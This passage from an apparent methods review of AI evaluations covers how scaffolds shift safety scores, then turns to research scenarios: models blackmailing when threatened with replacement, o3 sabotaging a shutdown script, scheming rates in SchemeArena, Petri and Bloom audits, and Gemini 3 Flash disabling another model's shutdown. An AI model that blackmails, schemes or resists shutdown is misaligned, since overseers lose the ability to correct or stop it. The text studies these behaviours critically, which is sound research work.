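| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, the variant recovers 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The added instruction could account for part of this recovery, and the variant ran separately from the other two set-ups. It was not tested on the sycophancy items, so the 60% does not apply to the pooled drop of 7.3 points.

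A smaller comparison supports the same explanation. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 28 points (14 items) under this map-reduce scaffold but only 4 points (2 items) under one from the software library LangChain, which also gives its workers the original question.

Longer reasoning does not explain the loss from map-reduce. When five models received the whole question and an instruction to reason step by step, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same 200 items, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

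The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure, so a result for a critic scaffold is specific to the prompt the critic was given. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions in the intermediate calls. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy moved by less than 4 points for every model. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, it fell by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 0.4 points (Opus) to 18.7 points (Llama 4). These figures are descriptive, without the significance tests in the registered plan, but the aggressive instructions lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models.

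### Multiple-choice and open answers

Because map-reduce turned closed questions into open-ended ones, Gringras also measured the effect of format directly. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
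| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the answer format shifted measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points. MMLU was harder in the open format, probably because a list of options lets a model recognise an answer that it couldn't produce unaided. On the sycophancy items, models gave in less often in the open format. This may be because the list of options shows them the answer that would please the user, though the experiment did not test this.

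A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open ones, so each difference combines the effects of format and scoring. For scoring to account for the whole sycophancy gap, the judge would have to pass about 30% of the sycophantic answers. For BBQ it would have to pass about 85% of the biased answers, but these are so rare that this is only about 5 of every 100 open answers. Another model audited 30 of the open BBQ responses and found no lenient verdicts. Even if lenient judging explained the entire gap, a sample of 30 would contain only one or two lenient verdicts on average, so the audit could easily have found none. Human grades for the open answers would be much better evidence.

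These results also complicate the explanation of why map-reduce lowers scores. Open questions scored higher than multiple-choice ones on BBQ and TruthfulQA, whereas map-reduce lowered the scores on both, so turning a closed question into an open one can't be harmful in itself. In the format experiment, the model saw the whole question and a judge accepted any suitable answer. Under map-reduce, workers saw only fragments, and the system's final answer still had to be a letter. The loss is better explained by a mismatch between the question the workers answered and the one the benchmark scored.

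Half of the responses in the format experiment came from a scaffold in which three workers each received the full question and a fourth call combined their answers. Delegation had almost no overall effect on accuracy when every worker had the whole question. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were right both with and without the scaffold. With open answers, 837 were right with it and 843 without it.

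The size of the format effect differs by model. On sycophancy, switching from multiple choice to open answers raised Opus's score by 32.9 points (from 42.1% to 75.0%) but GPT-5.2's by only 2.9 (from 57.1% to 60.0%), which put Opus ahead. Gringras takes this as evidence that format can reorder models. But Opus also led on the full set of 500 multiple-choice sycophancy items, with 49.0% to GPT-5.2's 42.5%. The 70 items in the format experiment seem to have favoured GPT-5.2 by chance, so the reversal may not hold on a larger set.

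### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce hardly changed the pooled rate on the sycophancy benchmark, which went from 33.8% to 34.2%, but the rates for individual models changed a great deal. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's view. It omits Gemini, whose responses on this benchmark were unusable.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
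|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

ReAct and the critic rank the five models in the same order as direct calls, so Kendall's τ with the direct calls is 1 for both. Map-reduce reverses three of the ten pairs, for a τ of 0.4. Someone who chose Opus because it was the least sycophantic model in direct calls would find it third of five under map-reduce.

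Gringras looked for the cause in the sub-questions a model writes when it splits the task. These may include details of the user's politics, values or opinions, which the workers then see. Opus included such details on 50.4% of items and Llama 4 on 25.8%. When Opus included them, 18.7% of its final answers resisted the user, compared with 46.0% when it did not. For Llama 4 the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. This suggests that map-reduce can shield the workers from the user's opinion if the splitting call leaves it out. But this is only a correlation. A model may be more likely to mention someone's politics when the question is political, and those questions may invite more agreement.

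A pooled score can hide changes in individual results even when no model's average moves much. On the control questions about AI, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of individual results switched between right and wrong.

### What the specification curves could and couldn't detect

For the main specification curve, Gringras varied which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. In all 18, map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe response (the share of safe responses divided by the share of unsafe ones), multiplying them by 0.51 to 0.73. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of its 384 specifications and significantly lowered safety in 233 of those 256.

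The result for the critic is much less stable. The critic slightly lowers measured safety in the full sample but significantly raises it in 74.2% of the exploratory specifications. The size of the map-reduce effect also depends on the analysis. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus loses 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and 10.7 points if the analyst leaves them out.

The 18 specifications share the same responses, so their agreement should be checked with a shuffling test like the one in the hurricane study. The registered plan included 500 random shufflings and 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the published curves have no such test. More importantly, every specification used workers that no longer had the answer options. A specification curve tests only the choices that the analyst varies, so this one gave a unanimous result without showing that the scaffold had changed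 the question.

The scoring method was a separate source of error. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword classifier to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. Gringras later returned to the registered method, a judge model, and checked five exploratory findings with both methods. Four of them changed. The apparent share of intermediate calls that leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%, and a 14.2-point softening in DeepSeek's responses to borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. A 28.6-point drop in agreement disappeared, and a division of models into three types held only for clear-cut requests. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces needless refusals, held, but the reduction was 13.7 points instead of 15.3.

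The keyword classifier tends to misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance, which makes it especially unsuitable for comparing scaffolds. The judge's verdicts are better supported. Opus, as a second judge, agreed with 94.7% of them (κ = 0.86), though GPT-5.2 agreed much less (κ = 0.49) on a small sample weighted towards longer responses.

In a side test of commercial agent software, two frameworks differed by 48 points, mostly because of a parsing bug. When the parser found no clearly marked answer, it searched for any single capital letter, so it recorded a response that began "I can determine that" as the answer "I". The bug mainly affected one framework, whose template led models to write about 765 characters, while the other's led them to write a single letter. Restricting the search to valid options cut the gap to 15 points, which was still due to formatting.

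In the same test, the software left the options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both faults by reading the raw prompts and responses. Neither affected the 60,112 main responses.

### The reliability of a single safety score

If an evaluator averages the four benchmarks and four set-ups into one number per model, the differences between models may not persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. Gringras estimates a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. This implies that real differences among models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.5 points for the error from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds. Much of that error arises because different models do well on different benchmarks.

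The 95% interval is wide, from 0.000 to 0.879, because only five models had complete data. The composite score could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable. The estimate also depends on the analysis: it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0.00 with the data from before the exclusions. These results are a good reason not to base a release decision on this composite, but they don't show that composite scores are unreliable in general.

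In the same study, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in individual responses and the choice of scaffold 0.5%, about 33 times less. Much of the benchmark share only reflects differences in difficulty, with direct rates ranging from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ. The scaffold share is small because single responses vary far more than the pooled rates for the four set-ups, with a variance of about 0.19 compared with about 0.0009. Zhang's judge prompts explained little of the variance in single labels for the same reason. A drop of 7.3 points is therefore compatible with a share of about half a percent.

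Claude Opus 4.6 was the main tool for building the evaluation software and was also one of the models tested. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the pooled effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains clear, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Checking for less visible advantages, such as prompts that happen to suit Opus, would require a replication with software built some other way.

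### Scaffolds that give the model the same information

Capability tests show a similar pattern, with the choice of scaffold having little effect when the competing scaffolds let the model see and do much the same things. METR normally uses two general scaffolds to measure how long a task models can complete. One is a version of ReAct. In the other, Triframe, one part of the system gives advice, several others propose actions and still others rate the proposals, and the system then carries out the best one. Critics suspected that using these scaffolds understated what models can do with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models.

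METR compared the scaffolds using a *bootstrap*, which resamples the results at random many times and repeats the comparison on each sample. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better, but the difference is not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. METR tested for a difference, not for equivalence, so these results don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

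All four scaffolds let a model act, see the result and act again. The company scaffolds add long instructions and features for working with a person, which matter less when no person is present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. Matching the scaffold to the model may still matter, since METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

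Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, the scaffolds that use more tokens would run out first, which would lower their scores.

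### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds matter much more when they determine what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out as it plays. ARC Prize runs the benchmark with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

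In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness for about $26,000 and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter for about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run cost less, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. In the cases Astra solved with both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. A model that loses its reasoning after each move probably has to spend tokens working out the same rules again.

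An earlier model had already shown this effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes July tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra show a similar improvement.

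Many reports, including one that TNW acknowledges as its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Changing Astra's harness therefore accounts for 37.2 points of the apparent 92.1-point gap, and the other 54.9 are the difference between the models under the same conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so readers have to check that two entries used the same one before comparing them.

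The Standard result is the better basis for comparing Astra with Sol, but the 99.9% result is the better measure of whether Astra can solve these games at all. For a dangerous capability, whether the model can do it at all is usually the more urgent question, and testing with only the Standard harness would have understated Astra's ability by 37 points.

### Tools and planning on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two scaffolds in which the model writes a plan before carrying it out. One of these two also has a component that reviews progress. Five models made three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder tasks.

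On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with its worst, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22 points more. These figures exclude runs that crashed because of a software fault. If the crashes count as failures, the gaps shrink to 14 and 10 points, because the fault mostly affected the planning scaffolds. Excluding the crashes avoids penalizing the planning scaffolds for the fault, but it could also inflate their scores if long, difficult tasks crashed more often.

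The scaffolds also differed in their tools. The two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page. Some of the advantage of planning may therefore come from better search. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, the opposite was true on the harder tasks once crashed runs were excluded, with Opus gaining the most from planning. GPT-5.5's three scores differed by at most 6 points. Starace notes that the interval for this gap just excludes zero, but the highest score minus the lowest can never be negative, so that is weak evidence of a real effect.

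### Comparing the influence of scaffolds and models

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models with both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After controlling for the benchmark and cost per run, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did.

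This seems to contradict Gringras's analysis, in which scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance and models 1.5%. But the agent benchmarks involve work such as writing code and searching the web, which a model can't do without suitable tools, whereas a model can answer a BBQ question in one call. Allowing for price also removes part of the difference between models, since more capable models usually cost more to run. And most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate their effects from the benchmark's. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that many of their results depend on using the leaderboard's general scaffold as the baseline. Many of the alternatives would look better against a weaker baseline.

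The scaffold's effect on model rankings varied by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, most models kept their places. On GAIA, the rank correlation between two scaffolds was only 0.17, which means about 58% of pairs of models kept the same order, little better than chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rank correlation between a specialised scaffold and Claude Code was negative.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with the scaffold that people will use if the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and taking the best result from several scaffolds if the aim is to find the limit of what a model can do. The first approach suits safety questions such as whether a company's chatbot flatters its users, and the second suits tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can choose the scaffold. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so evaluators taking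 the second approach should run the best-scoring scaffold again and report the new result.

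## Hand-written scenarios and automated behaviour audits

Some safety tests place a model in an invented situation and record what it does. In a typical scenario, the model is an assistant at a company, with a goal and access to email. The scenario then reveals to the model that someone plans to replace it and that the same person is having an affair. The evaluator checks whether the model deceives or blackmails anyone, or interferes with its own shutdown.

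Every sentence of a hand-written scenario can be adjusted, and authors often revise the text until the behaviour appears. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) suggests trying drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily, and then refining the drafts. The rate of bad behaviour in a finished scenario therefore depends partly on how long its author kept revising.

### The blackmail scenario and a replication

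The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, June 2025), which varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was about to replace the model. It also compared runs in which the model took the situation as real with runs in which the model said it was a test. A threat of replacement sometimes led to blackmail even without a conflict of goals, and instructions not to harm people did not reliably prevent blackmail.

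*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that Anthropic's own supplementary material describes a scenario that ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. Varying the goal and the threat can't show what the model would do if it had a legitimate alternative.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeats the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with four newer models: GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model faced each scenario three times under each of two reasoning prompts, for a total of 48 runs. None ended in a harmful action. If every run had the same chance of harm, this result would be compatible with a harm rate of up to about 6%.

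The 48 runs provide limited evidence on blackmail because at most 12 of them were blackmail runs that finished. Under one of the two prompts, all 12 blackmail runs reached the response limit before the model stated its final action, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail every time. Zero harmful actions in 12 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 22%.

The paper's preferred explanation is that developers' training now covers these widely published scenarios. The models may also behave better in general, or recognise a famous test. A new scenario with the same structure but different details would help distinguish these explanations.

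### The wording of a shutdown instruction

Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after a warning that it must comply. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged it less often.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests whether unclear instructions could explain this. The researchers built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

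| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance mention, and shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

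When Palisade clarified its own instructions, some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than the wording Google DeepMind had written, though each team considered its instruction clear. Google DeepMind's version also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The increase from 84% to 100% therefore reflects both a statement of priorities and a practical instruction.

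The table has no results for ambiguous instructions combined with the threat of replacement. Google DeepMind first clarified the instructions and only then raised the stakes by telling the model that a newer one would replace it. Compliance was already at 100% by then, so the experiment could not show whether the threat matters when instructions are ambiguous. A two-by-two design that varied both the clarity of the instructions and the presence of the threat would test that interaction.

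Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguity explains the resistance better than a survival drive, but does not rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter on the post objected that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and that a model might follow this reasoning but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that the model need only have reasoned about the task at hand, without any general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that such reasoning, repeated across many tasks, is the worry.

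The last row of the table shows that all three models complied with shutdown every time after finishing the task. Models that valued survival for its own sake might be expected to resist then too, so the result helps with part of this dispute. It does not show whether models resisted during the task because they were confused about priorities or because they were deliberately protecting the task, since finishing the task removes both reasons.

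### Goals, pressure and hints in 400 scenarios

A single scenario can't show whether a factor matters in general. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varies the same factors across 400 model-written scenarios to study *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's users or developers would not want. Each scenario has a harmless short-term task. The evaluator can add a long-term goal (such as ensuring the model's own continued deployment), pressure to succeed, hints about how to scheme, or monitoring.

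Four of the set-ups test every combination of goal and pressure. With neither, a judge model detected scheming in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the target model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A goal alone raised the rate to 74% to 81%, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

Two features of the design probably inflate these figures. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint. This selects scenarios in which a goal works, so the effect would probably be smaller in an unselected set. The judge's verdicts on innocent behaviour are also doubtful. On a human-labelled sample, it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and found every case of scheming, which is possible only if it also labelled every run that people considered innocent as scheming. The 22% to 32% found without a goal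 is therefore much less certain than the large rise when a goal is added.

The comparison between models depended on the amount of help in the prompt.

| Set-up | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| Light hint | 70.9% | 63.1% |
| Detailed hint | 98.0% | 68.7% |

The two models are nearly tied with only a goal, but 29 points apart with detailed hints. Ruan and colleagues treat the hinted set-ups as tests of *capability*, whether a model can scheme when guided, and the set-ups without a goal or hints as tests of *propensity*, how likely it is to scheme unprompted. Reporting only the last row as "scheming" would mislead readers about how differently the two models behave without help.

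### How Petri and Bloom work

Anthropic has released two tools that use models to run whole audits. One of them, *Petri* (2025), starts from short seed instructions that a researcher writes. In one, the auditor model has to pose as a partner in a wealth-management firm and plant a file showing that the firm will soon push high-risk investments on all its clients. The auditor invents the details and tools, plays the user and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

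*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the work. Given a description of one behaviour, a model explains what to look for (understanding), devises scenarios (ideation), plays the user and simulates the tools (rollout), and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10 (judgment). The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Both tools adapt to the target model, so two models given the same seed may face different conversations. Bloom can end a conversation as soon as the behaviour appears, and Petri's auditor can retry after a refusal, so the number of attempts is not fixed. Bloom can send identical prompts to every model, but only in single-turn tests.

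To test whether Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten artificial quirks, then compared these models with the unmodified ones. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model already showed about as often as the modified one.

### Which stages the developers varied

The next table gives the main experiments in which Anthropic or Gupta and colleagues changed the model at one or more stages.

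| Tool and stage | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, ideation | four models wrote questions to test political bias | GPT-5's were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant |
| Bloom, rollout | four models ran the same scenarios for three quirks | on one quirk, GPT-5 separated the two versions by 1 point and the others by about 6 |
| Bloom, judgment | different judges scored 40 transcripts | correlation with human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
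| Petri, auditor and judge | five models took both roles, in all 25 pairings | GPT-5 as judge gave OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did |

Petri's design is better for studying how stages interact. Five auditors each tested all 14 target models on 111 seed instructions, and five judges scored every transcript, giving 2,775 scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best average results across all 25 auditor-judge pairings. An evaluator who used GPT-5 as the only judge might well have put GPT-5 ahead.

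Even this design kept the auditor's instructions fixed, and they seem to affect the results. With an earlier version of the instructions, o4-mini drew out much more misbehaviour than the other auditors, but with the released version no auditor was clearly the best. Each auditor also ran each seed only once per target, so a surprising result on one seed could come from the auditor or from chance.

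Gupta and colleagues varied Bloom's stages separately, using different behaviours and target models, so their experiments can't show, for example, whether a judge is more lenient on scenarios it wrote. They used Claude Opus 4.1 for every evaluator role in their main comparison of 16 models on four behaviours, and did not repeat the comparison with another evaluator.

They did test whether rankings survive other changes, using four Claude models and one behaviour, a model's tendency to favour itself when asked to judge neutrally. They measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W:

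W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²/[m²(n³ − n)]

where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over m settings, R̄ is the average of those sums and n is the number of models. W is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking and 0 if the sums are all equal. It was 0.66 across five numbers of example transcripts, 0.63 across four conversation lengths and 0.38 across four levels of reasoning effort for the evaluator. Gupta and colleagues call the rankings mostly robust to the first two changes.

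That description is too generous, because one consistent model is enough to produce a high W, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly every setting. If it always ranked last for bias and the other three were ordered at random, the expected W would be 0.68 for five settings and 0.70 for four, slightly above the observed values. The results support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 is the least biased of the four, but they don't show a stable order among the other three. Even Sonnet 4.5's rank may have changed with reasoning effort. W can't fall below 0.6 if one of four models is always last, so a value of 0.38 means that Sonnet 4.5 did not hold last place alone in at least one setting.

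The number of conversations can also overstate how much an audit has tested. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. If results within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations would give about as much information as 17 independent ones. When Gupta and colleagues repeated scenarios five times, results varied most for scenarios with middling average scores, much as scores vary most for borderline responses in studies of judges.

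### What moved the whistleblowing rate

Anthropic also used Petri for a scenario ablation. The target model worked inside a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task, and the judge looked for attempts to report it. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers chose four factors to vary across several models.

Models that acted autonomously were much more likely to report the wrongdoing than models that answered to a user. They were less likely to report it if the organisation's leaders appeared uninvolved. Suspicious remarks, such as one that the regulator must not find out, measurably raised the reporting rate only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. A factor identified in one model's transcripts may therefore not matter for others.

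The fourth change removed the wrongdoing. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe, although colleagues wanted it kept quiet. Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often. Anthropic sees this as evidence that the models were partly playing a role in a story. Without this control, an evaluator might have read every report as an ethical judgment about harm.

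### Belief that the scenario is a test

A model that interprets a scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs. With the advance warning, this share rose to 89%, but the number of such runs fell from roughly 307 to 142 because far fewer runs were non-compliant.

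If a model misbehaves at rate r₁ when it suspects a test and r₀ when it does not, and suspects a test in a share s of runs, its measured rate is

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

A hypothetical model with r₁ = 5%, r₀ = 40% and s = 60% has a measured rate of 19%. If more realistic scenarios cut s to 32%, the measured rate rises to about 29%, although the model has not changed.

In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tried to make target models less likely to suspect that they were being tested. It rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, then ran ten target models with each change alone and with both. For Claude models, the median reduction in stated awareness of being tested was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. If the two changes worked independently, the combined reduction would be about 51%, so their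 effects overlap only slightly.

Misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models after the scenarios were rewritten. This could mean that suspicion had little effect on their behaviour, but the rewriting also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Some models missed them, and several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The missed opportunities could have offset an increase in misbehaviour caused by lower suspicion.

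Evaluators can instead discard transcripts in which the model mentions a test. When Gupta and colleagues removed Sonnet 4.5's conversations with high scores for test awareness, lack of realism or invalidity, the elicitation rate rose slightly. Filtering does not isolate the effect of the model's belief that it is being tested either, because scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the others in other ways. It also misses suspicions that the model does not express.

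### Existence claims and rate claims

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They argue that a contrived blackmail scenario reveals little about a model's propensity for such behaviour or how often it would occur in the real world. They also ask for innocuous controls, because a model might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert while learning that another is better, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity.

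Defenders can reply that a single realistic failure proves the behaviour is possible. Researchers who found that a model would deceive its manager about insider trading called their result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely such deception was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues answer that even a worst-case claim must be replicable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have made a mistake, and only repeated wrong calls would suggest cheating.

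These two claims need different evidence. An existence claim holds if at least one configuration in the envelope reliably produces the behaviour, so finding other configurations that don't produce it is no refutation. A rate claim is about an average,

rate = Σ w_c × r_c

where r_c is the rate of the behaviour in configuration c and w_c is how often that configuration occurs in use. Suppose that one of ten versions of a scenario produces blackmail in 80% of runs and the other nine never do. The existence claim is true. The rate is 8% if the ten versions are equally common, but 0.08% if the harmful one makes up a thousandth of real use.

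Sensitivity analysis can still weaken a claim that a behaviour exists by changing how that behaviour should be described. Google DeepMind's results do not overturn the finding that models sometimes sabotage a shutdown script, but they undermine its use as evidence of a survival drive. A developer deciding whether an agent should be able to edit its own shutdown script has enough reason to add a safeguard whatever the cause of the sabotage, but the cause matters much more for forecasts about future models.

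*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three easily confused claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that some will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The first is an existence claim, and Palisade's experiments are directly relevant to it. The paper also argues that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

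Claims about how often a behaviour occurs in use need weights for how often each scenario arises, which scenario studies rarely collect. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports one attempt to collect such information. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never stress it. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, yet Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model, with which it had a history of friendly interaction, in 99.7% of trials. Some kinds of sabotage therefore don't require goal-stressing language, but the 99.7% rate comes from one invented situation. To estimate how often this sabotage happens in use, researchers would also need to know how often agents have both a reason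 to protect another model and access to its shutdown mechanism.

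## From task results to a headline figure: the METR time horizon

Once every run has a score, a statistical model often converts the scores into the headline figure. The best-known example is METR's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. AISI's horizon for cyber tasks is similar but uses an 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR gives priority to models whose results will help it assess the risks of autonomous AI.

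METR publishes its data and analysis code, so others can recalculate the horizons under different assumptions without rerunning any models. METR did this itself in March 2026, after finding a mistake in its calculation.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five long research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. They take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

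p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An equivalent form is p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Two models with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore have very different 80% horizons.

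| | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a 1-minute task | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| On a 1-hour task | 81.6% | 92.3% |
| On a 12-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| On a 30-hour task | 36.6% | 28.6% |
| 80% horizon | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |

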